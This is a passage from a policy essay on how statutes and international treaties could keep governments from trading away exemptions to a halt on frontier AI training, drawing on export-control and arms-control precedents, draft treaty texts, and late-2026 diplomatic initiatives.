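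Courts do enforce limits on presidents, even on policies presidents care about deeply. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court rejected Trump's emergency tariffs. The company that sued, a maker of educational toys, had a clear injury because it had to pay the tariffs. But the ruling came just over a year after the first of them took effect, and Trump turned to a different tariff law the day the Court ruled.

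A delay like that would be far more damaging under a halt. In a year, a cluster of 100,000 H100s could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations, more than 100 times the EU's threshold for extra obligations on developers. The government can refund a tariff, but a court could not be sure that every copy of a trained model had been deleted. The statute should therefore send challenges straight to an appeals court with a short deadline, as the TikTok law did. It should also name the other laws that officials may not use to grant an exemption.

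Congress cannot give everyone standing to sue. A company that obeys the halt while its competitor gets an exemption would have standing, though it might prefer to ask for an exemption itself. A clause modeled on the False Claims Act may work better against companies that train without permission. That act lets a private person sue a company that has defrauded the government and keep part of the money recovered. The clause would give an engineer who discovered a forbidden training run a reason to sue even if the attorney general did not. However, the government can usually have such suits dismissed, and some judges think they give private people too much executive power.

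### Where the money goes

The administration used tariff law to collect its 25 per cent despite ECRA's fee ban, so a halt statute should ban any payment tied to an exemption, whatever law authorises it and whoever receives it. The ban should cover company shares, promised factories and donations to causes that officials favour, but not a fixed fee for reviewing an application. The statute should also void any exemption tied to a banned payment, so that the company loses what it paid for.

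### When the power expires

A statute can expire on a set date unless Congress renews it. This helps keep a restriction from outlasting its purpose, but it also gives opponents of a halt regular chances to end it by doing nothing. If each renewal had an 80 per cent chance of passing, a halt that needed four renewals would have a 41 per cent chance of surviving. An expiry date also may not limit the executive. ECRA's predecessor lapsed in 2001, and presidents used emergency powers to keep its export rules in force until 2018.

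The history of satellite exports shows the opposite danger. After reports that American companies had helped China improve its rockets, Congress classed commercial satellites as weapons and moved their licensing from the Commerce Department to the State Department in 1999. Foreign buyers then had to get arms-export approval even for ordinary communications satellites. European manufacturers began offering satellites without American parts, and by 2007 a Chinese rocket had launched one. Congress did not let the president loosen the classification until 2013, and it kept the ban on exports to China.

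Khawam cites the satellite law as evidence that Congress can restrict exports by statute, but he warns that a ban can persist through inertia after its reasons have weakened. He would prefer a review process even for the best chips. The danger of an outdated ban may be smaller for chips, because Chinese buyers have no equal alternative yet. FDD Action's *S. 4456, AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), which supports the bill, cites an estimate that the best American chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's and that the gap will grow to 17 times by 2027.

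A statute imposing a halt could give exemptions short expiry dates and leave the limit in force until Congress changes it. Regular votes would still make members reconsider the limit, and the halt would continue if Congress failed to hold one.

### Model clauses

The following clauses put these choices into plain words. A drafter would still have to define the training limit and the chips it covers.

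> 1. No official may permit training above the limit, by licence, waiver or promise not to enforce, except as this Act allows.

A president might claim a constitutional power to train a military model anyway. The clause could not physically prevent that, but companies that helped would take a legal risk that could outlast the administration.

> 2. Four of the five commissioners must approve an exemption. If fewer than four are in office, nobody may grant one. Staff shall continue to renew existing licences on unchanged terms.

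Two commissioners could block an exemption that everyone else thought safe, or demand a favour for their votes. Senators could do the same by leaving commission seats empty. This is a drawback, but existing services would keep running in the meantime.

> 3. Before approving an exemption, the commission must publish its evidence, any dissent, the size of the training run and everything that anyone has offered in return.

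Companies would object that disclosure exposes their plans, and some of the evidence could help an attacker. The commission could give the technical details to Congress in secret, but it should not be able to hide who received an exemption or what they gave for it.

> 4. An exemption takes effect only if Congress approves it by joint resolution. Each house must vote within 30 days, on one exemption at a time and without amendments. The commission may tighten the limit after notifying Congress.

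Most members of Congress know little about training runs, and AI companies would lobby them heavily. Congress could trade the halt away too, although it would have to do so in public. Courts may also dislike a commission having open-ended power to tighten the limit on training, so the statute should set a minimum below which the commission cannot lower it.

> 5. In an emergency, the president may exempt one named project for 14 days, up to a fixed amount of computing. Only Congress may extend or repeat the exemption.

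The 2019 arms sales show how readily a president may declare an emergency. But if the statute had no waiver, a president facing an attack might ignore all of it. The cap on computing is essential because a cluster of 100,000 H100s could perform almost 5 × 10²⁵ operations in 14 days.

> 6. Nobody may ask for, offer or accept anything of value in return for an exemption. Applicants shall pay only a fixed fee to cover the cost of review.

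This clause would be easier to enforce against an announced percentage of sales than against a private understanding that a company will build a factory in a politically useful state, because such an understanding is hard to prove.

> 7. Officials may not relax the halt, or threaten to impose it on anyone, to obtain a concession on another subject. They may offer concessions to persuade another state to join it.

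Courts would probably not police what a president tells a foreign leader, but they could more easily stop the commission from carrying out a forbidden bargain once it became public. The clause would also rule out some deals that might benefit the country, which defenders of flexible controls would consider a serious loss.

> 8. A competitor harmed by an unlawful exemption may sue to stop it, and the court must rule within 30 days. Anyone may sue a company that trains above the limit without permission and keep a share of the penalty.

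Rivals could use these suits to harass one another and learn how each other's models work. To limit this, judges could examine the technical evidence in private and make plaintiffs pay for baseless claims. Thirty days is very little time for a hard case, so the exemption should stay suspended until the court rules.

> 9. An exemption lasts no more than 90 days. The limit remains in force until Congress changes it, and each house must vote on it every two years.

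If the danger proved smaller than feared, inertia could keep the limit in place for years, as it did with the satellite controls. A fixed date for a vote also gives foreign governments and companies a time to apply pressure, much as the trade truce did with the Affiliates Rule.

> 10. Officials may stop a chip only to enforce the training limit. They may not use the system to punish critics, favour a company or collect information they do not need. An operator can get a court hearing within three days, and an emergency stop ends after 14 days unless the commission publishes evidence for continuing it.

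An operator hiding a forbidden run could use the hearing to gain time, so the chips should stay off until the court decides. If the court finds that officials acted without good reason, the government should compensate the operator. Foreign operators would have less reason to trust the clause, because they would be asking an American court to overrule the American government about chips in their own country.

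## Sharing control with other states

A president and a majority in Congress could together repeal any American halt law. If exemptions also needed the consent of other states, a company would have to persuade governments that gained nothing from its payment to Washington. Governments have shared export controls and sanctions since the 1940s, and the rules for exceptions have varied widely between these arrangements.

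### CoCom and Wassenaar

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their embargo on the Soviet bloc through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which met in Paris from 1950 to 1994. It had no treaty and no enforcement staff. A member that wanted to sell an embargoed item asked the others for an exception, and any one of them could refuse the request.

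In the 1970s members approved most requests for exceptions, and the United States made more of them than any other member. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, the United States said it would approve no more significant exceptions for the Soviet Union. Because approval had to be unanimous, this blocked those exceptions for every member for more than nine years, until President George H. W. Bush reversed the decision in 1989. European companies lost sales during that time.

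CoCom's unanimity rule gave no protection when all the members wanted the same exception. In 1985 they made approvals easier for China, which they saw as a counterweight to Moscow. The rule also couldn't stop a determined member from acting alone. In 1957 Britain announced it would ignore CoCom's stricter controls on China, and most of the other members followed. Companies also cheated. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine sold advanced milling machines to a Soviet shipyard after telling Japanese officials they were simpler models. The shipyard could use the machines to make quieter submarine propellers.

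CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, has 42 members, including Russia. They agree on a list of weapons and dual-use goods to control, but each government decides for itself what to license. If a government approves a sale of certain sensitive goods that another member has recently refused, it only has to tell the others afterwards.

The Dutch government could therefore decide on its own in 2018 to license ASML to sell an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine to a Chinese customer, although the machine was on the common list. American officials lobbied the Dutch for months, and the licence expired in 2019 before ASML had shipped anything. The pressure worked, but Washington had no right to refuse the licence and had to lobby the Dutch government after it was granted.

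The rule for exceptions determines whether extra members make a control stronger or weaker. Suppose five states decide independently whether to exempt a company, and each has a 30 per cent chance of agreeing. If any one of them can grant the exemption, the company has an 83 per cent chance of getting it. If all five must agree, its chance is about 0.2 per cent, but this rises to 30 per cent if four of them simply follow the fifth.

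Al Ramiah and colleagues list the Wassenaar Arrangement among the models for their Compute Pause Button. The arrangement would be a poor model for exemptions from a halt, since companies could move their training to whichever member was most willing to allow it.

Every addition to the Wassenaar control list needs consensus, and Russia has been able to block new controls since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Britain, France, Japan, the United States and several others got round this by adopting matching national controls on quantum computers and some chipmaking technology. An AI halt that needed unanimity to lower its training limit would have the same problem. Matching national limits would not solve it, because states that did not adopt the lower limit would still be free to train above it.

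### The waiver for India

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their exports of nuclear technology, had a rule close to what a halt would need. After 1992 its members agreed not to sell reactors or fuel to a country outside the five recognised nuclear powers unless that country accepted international inspections at all its nuclear sites. India, which had tested nuclear weapons, refused these inspections. Any exception needed the consent of every member, and by 2008 there were 45.

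The United States wanted an exception for India as part of a new strategic partnership, and American, French and Russian companies hoped to sell reactors there. In return, India offered to open 14 of its 22 power reactors to inspectors and to continue its voluntary moratorium on testing. Members proposed dozens of amendments at a meeting in August 2008. Some members, including Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, wanted trade to stop automatically if India tested again.

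The group met again two weeks later. American officials pressed the remaining opponents at the highest level, and India's foreign minister issued a statement reaffirming the moratorium. On 6 September the group approved the waiver by consensus, without the automatic stop.

The small states could have blocked the waiver, and they did win a delay and a public statement. But each had to weigh a general interest in non-proliferation against its relations with the United States and India, and none wanted to be the last to refuse. Consensus works much less well when the most powerful member is asking for the exception. The same problem would arise in a halt whenever the United States or China wanted an exemption for one of its own companies.

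India opened the reactors as promised, so the other members got a real concession. But they also set a precedent, and China soon agreed to build two more reactors in Pakistan, which had no waiver, arguing that an older contract covered them.

### Sanctions that return by default

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran allowed a veto to restore sanctions instead of blocking them. The UN Security Council lifted its sanctions in return for limits on Iran's nuclear programme. Western governments feared that Russia or China would veto their return, so the negotiators agreed on "snapback". If a participant in the deal complained of a serious breach, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, including the one that had complained.

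The United States tried to trigger the snapback mechanism in 2020, two years after leaving the Iran nuclear deal. Thirteen of the other 14 Security Council members objected that it was no longer a participant, and the attempt failed. Britain, France and Germany were still participants when they triggered snapback on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before their power to do so expired. They offered to delay it by up to six months if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington.

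Only four of the Council's 15 members voted on 19 September to keep the sanctions lifted. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also got four votes, and the sanctions returned on 27 September. Russia and China refused to recognise them.

Snapback kept any government from trading its veto to Iran, as its designers intended. The Europeans could still bargain, but their demands concerned the nuclear programme. But snapback could not make Moscow and Beijing enforce the sanctions, and Iran responded by ending an inspection agreement it had reached only weeks before. A halt could use the same default, with every exemption lapsing unless all the keyholders renewed it. It should not let a state that loses a benefit also stop the inspections, because the other states need them most at that point.

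### States that could refuse

Several governments besides Washington and Beijing could demand a say, because the chip industry cannot work without companies under their jurisdiction, such as ASML in the Netherlands and TSMC in Taiwan. Scher and colleagues also point to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside an AI processor, which two or three companies dominate. Of these, SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean and Micron is American. Japan makes much of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that chipmakers need for lithography, and Germany's Zeiss makes the mirrors in ASML's machines.

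Scher and Thiergart point out that keeping AI chips in a few countries reduces the number of governments whose participation is crucial. But fewer governments then have to agree to an exemption, so a designer may want to include more states than enforcement requires.

Supplier states could agree to withhold machines, memory and spare parts from any country that exempted a company without their consent. This would be a strong threat against a country building new factories but a weak one against a company with a full data centre, which could finish its training run long before it needed a replacement part. The suppliers would need keys to the operating licences to block an exemption directly. They could get those keys by refusing to supply new equipment until they had them.

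The independence of the states sharing control would be doubtful. The Dutch company ASML's machines contain American technology, which gives the United States jurisdiction over many of its sales, and South Korea, Japan and Taiwan depend on American military support. China can also put pressure on these states. In September 2025 the Dutch government issued an order taking control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, carmakers warned of production stoppages, and the Dutch government suspended the order in November.

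Supplier states would also lose money under a halt. South Korea earns a large share of its export income from memory chips, and ASML is one of the most valuable companies in Europe. An exemption that led to new orders would benefit these states even without a bribe. At least one key should therefore go to a state with little stake in AI companies or chipmaking. Such a state would be easier to pressure in other ways, as the India waiver showed, so the designer might give that key to several small states jointly and keep their individual votes secret.

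Taiwan raises a separate difficulty, because Beijing would not accept it as a party to a treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement Taiwan has for nuclear weapons. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but says it observes the treaty's principles, and it admits international inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. A similar arrangement for chips would let inspectors monitor TSMC but would not give Taiwan a vote.

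### Treaty proposals for a halt

MIRI's draft by Scher and colleagues is the most complete treaty text. An Executive Council, initially only the United States and China, would set policy by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would keep a register of chips, approve transfers and propose changes to the limits. Council members would fund the Technical Body through fixed contributions, so it would earn nothing from approving a request.

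Countries would have 120 days to move every cluster above the draft treaty's small size limit into declared facilities, and would update their registers every 90 days. They would give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips. Sales to other parties would normally be approved and sales to outsiders refused. Exports of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of both Washington and Beijing, even when the buyer was a party. The draft treats equipment more strictly because chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, while a factory can keep making them after its owner has left the treaty.

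Training runs above the monitoring threshold would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector on site. The technical body's director-general could allow runs above the absolute limit for safety tests, medical technology and similar purposes, unless either Council member vetoed them.

Washington could not sell an exemption alone, because Beijing could veto it, but the two could still swap exemptions. If each government wanted a large training run for its own leading company, each could agree not to veto the other's. All the other parties would share the danger, but the draft gives them no vote on exemptions and lets the Council amend the treaty without them. Requiring most of the other parties to approve any run above the limit would make such a swap harder. Scher and colleagues kept the Council small so that it could react quickly, and a wider vote on exemptions would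 slow it only a little, because the Council could still tighten the limit on its own.

The draft already makes urgent tightening easier, since the director-general may change the thresholds at once if waiting would be dangerous. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. The draft is weaker on inspections of suspected secret sites. These need consensus on the Council, so the United States and China could each block a visit to their own territory. The two governments' intelligence services would have to make up for that.

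Other proposals borrow more from nuclear agreements. Ansari describes one by Haydn Belfield that includes an inspection agency and a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Another, by Rebecca Scholefield and colleagues, is a conditional safety treaty with mutual verification, under which auditors could pause a model's development if they found the risks unacceptable. Both depend on verification technology that Ansari does not consider ready.

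A treaty also needs a legitimate way to end the halt, or states that think the danger has passed will ask for exemptions instead. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examined eight areas of arms control and environmental law and found no treaty that specified the conditions for fulfilling its purpose. Finke proposes a five-year agreement between China and the NATO countries. During that time, a new organisation would determine the conditions for raising the training limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The parties would then accept these conditions, extend the agreement for two years or end it.

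Conditions written in advance are much harder to bargain away than a decision left to diplomats, because everyone can ask whether they have been met. The fixed term is less attractive because, as with an expiry date in a statute, a government could end the halt by refusing an extension. Finke acknowledges that developers who expected the limit to expire would also spend the last months preparing to train. MIRI's draft has no end date.

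### The initiatives of late 2026

Governments are far from agreeing to any of these treaties. The initiatives that leaders announced in November 2026 would not commit a state to limiting training, registering chips or seeking consent for an exemption.

France published the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) on 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it along with ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The United States and China did not. In the version published as Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories accept that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), they promised shutdown mechanisms and shared warnings about serious incidents but set no deadlines or common limits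 on risk. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth. A company that operates its own shutdown mechanism also decides whether to use it, so the promise offers no protection against a training run that both the company and its government want.

On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks with independent oversight within a year. A UN treaty could bind the states that ratified it, but Guterres cannot require countries to negotiate one, and Taiwan is not a UN member.

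A week later Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office statement *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails: human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and beneficial use. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish draft standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The statement does not mention chips or a halt. It would be useful that the G20 includes the United States, China, Japan and South Korea. But neither Taiwan nor the Netherlands is a member in its own right, and G20 declarations are not legally binding.

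The compact could still help prepare for a halt, because independent checks would give governments practice at verifying what developers tell them. Human control means little unless people can "tell when it is going wrong and step in", as the British statement puts it. Scher and colleagues describe a staged route to their treaty that starts with a joint American and Chinese declaration, followed by confidential disclosures about data centres and advance notice of large training runs, and only then by limits. The 2026 initiatives have not reached even the first stage, because the United States and China have not made such a declaration.

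### Exchanging chips for participation

The best argument for keeping export controls negotiable is that the United States may need something to offer China for joining a halt. Chinese companies want advanced chips, and Washington can allow their sale. If Congress banned the sales without exception, negotiators would have less to offer in return for China's participation, the most valuable concession they could ask for.

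Selling chips to China would also be less dangerous than it is today. Washington withholds them mainly because Chinese developers could use them to train better models. If inspectors could verify that China was observing the same training limit as everyone else, the chips could only run permitted work. Under the NPT, countries without nuclear weapons similarly accept inspections in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology. MIRI's draft would extend this kind of exchange to every country, with a presumption that parties may buy AI chips and outsiders may not.

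The offer would probably work best with countries in the Gulf and South-East Asia that want data centres and have no chip industry. It is weaker for China, which held back H200s that its own companies wanted. Beijing might care more about lithography machines, but those would be the most dangerous thing to give it, since China could use them to make its own chips if the halt collapsed. The offer loses value every year as Huawei improves, so supporters of this exchange have good reason to want it soon.

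A country could join the agreement, collect its chips and then leave. Suppose a new party is due to receive 120,000 chips, and suppliers ship 10,000 a month, each batch after a clean inspection. If the country breaks the agreement after three months, it has 30,000 chips and loses the other 90,000. Suppliers have less leverage once they have delivered everything, so the chips should also need licences to operate. It would be safer still for the country to rent computing power from a data centre in another country, because the owner could end the service.

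### Keeping unrelated favours out

The United States has already traded chip access for promises of security and investment. In a May 2025 agreement on AI data centres, the United Arab Emirates made the exports safer by promising to protect American chips from diversion. It also paid for access by promising to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large as its own.

A treaty could separate chip shipments from trade negotiations by listing in advance everything a country must do to receive chips: register them, admit inspectors and obey the training limit. Every country that met these conditions would get the same terms. Once a technical body certified that a country had met them, shipments would follow automatically, so trade negotiators could not withhold the chips.

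| Deal | What the other side gave | Did it serve the control's purpose? | Were the terms open to others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| India waiver, 2008 | Inspections at 14 reactors; a repeated promise not to test | Partly | No |
| Chips for the UAE, 2025 | Protection against diversion; investment in American data centres | Only the protection | No |
| Suspension of the Affiliates Rule, 2025 | A pause in mineral controls; soybean purchases | No | No |
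| H200 licences, 2026 | 25 per cent of the chips' value | No | Partly: other American chip companies could pay too |
| Chips for joining a halt (proposed) | Registration, inspections and the training limit | Yes | Yes |

The treaty should let countries trade access to chips, because a participating country can buy 100,000 of them for permitted work without undermining the halt. It should never let them trade exemptions from the limit, because allowing a forbidden training run would undermine the halt no matter how many inspections the country accepted in return.

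Some cases would be hard to classify. China might offer steady gallium exports in return for more chips and argue that the two were related, since chipmakers use gallium. Drafters should reject the argument, because nobody could learn from the exports what Chinese data centres were doing.

Some states might not join the halt if it ruled out all trades of concessions on unrelated matters. In 2004 the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases could not take effect without Russia. That May, the European Union settled its terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and President Putin said this would help with Kyoto. Russia ratified the protocol in November. The trade saved the treaty, although WTO entry had nothing to do with greenhouse gases. The model statute would allow an offer of this kind.

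States would still have an incentive to threaten to leave so that others would pay them to stay. The treaty could reduce this incentive by fixing each country's benefits when it joins. Some of it would remain, because governments would find it very hard to refuse a payment that kept a major power in the halt.

### When a major party leaves

Most security treaties let a state leave if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. Notice periods vary widely.

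| Agreement | Notice | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | 2 years | Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty ended in 1936 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 3 months | North Korea gave notice in 1993 and left in 2003, though many states dispute that it did so validly |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | 6 months | The United States gave notice in 2001 and left in 2002 |
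| Finke's proposal | 4 months | – |
| MIRI's draft | 12 months | – |

Finke chose four months because that is about the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre. If a country outside the agreement suddenly acquired enough chips to catch up, a member could leave in time to stay ahead. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

MIRI's longer period gives the other parties time to make the departure safe. The departing state would have to place its large clusters and chipmaking equipment under Council-approved control, or disable them. If it later worked towards superintelligence, the others could respond with sanctions, cyberattacks or, as a last resort, military strikes.

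Those terms might deter a small country, but they are hard to believe when applied to the United States or China, since each has nuclear weapons and would be surrendering the hardware to its main rival. The withdrawal article also doesn't suspend a departing Council member's vote, so that member could block the arrangements for its own disarmament. A party facing a fast-moving outsider might also cheat rather than wait a year. It would be better to let the remaining parties raise the limit together for a fixed period, so that a member could respond to the outsider without leaving.

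The consequences would depend on which country left. American companies own most of the world's AI chips, so if the United States withdrew, they could start training immediately on their existing hardware. The Netherlands and South Korea could stop supplying chipmaking machines and memory, but that would mainly slow the next generation of data centres. China has fewer chips and a more complete domestic supply chain, so its exit would do less damage at first but be harder to contain later.

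Scher and colleagues mention stronger options. The United States and China could each hold a switch that permanently disabled the other's clusters, but either government could threaten to use it to win concessions on any issue. The two countries could also put their main data centres in third countries, which would give the hosts similar leverage. Operating licences that several states must renew look safer, because if a state left the agreement and later returned, its chips could start again.

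North Korea's case shows how a state can use the notice period to bargain. It announced its withdrawal from the NPT in March 1993 and suspended it in June, one day before it was due to take effect, after the United States had agreed to talks. The next year the United States promised it two power reactors and regular shipments of fuel oil in return for freezing its nuclear programme. When North Korea decided to leave in 2003, it argued that only one day of its notice remained. A halt treaty should therefore restart the full period whenever a state withdraws its notice and gives it again. Finke notes another useful rule in the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, under which a withdrawal cannot take effect while the departing state is at war. A government that expected to lose a war might ignore that rule, but it would then be openly breaching the treaty.

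American law makes it easier to leave a treaty than to join one. The Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, yet George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty without asking Congress. In 2023 Congress prohibited presidents from leaving NATO unless two-thirds of the Senate approves or Congress passes a new act allowing it. A halt statute could restrict withdrawal from a halt agreement in the same way, although no court has yet decided whether such a restriction binds a president.
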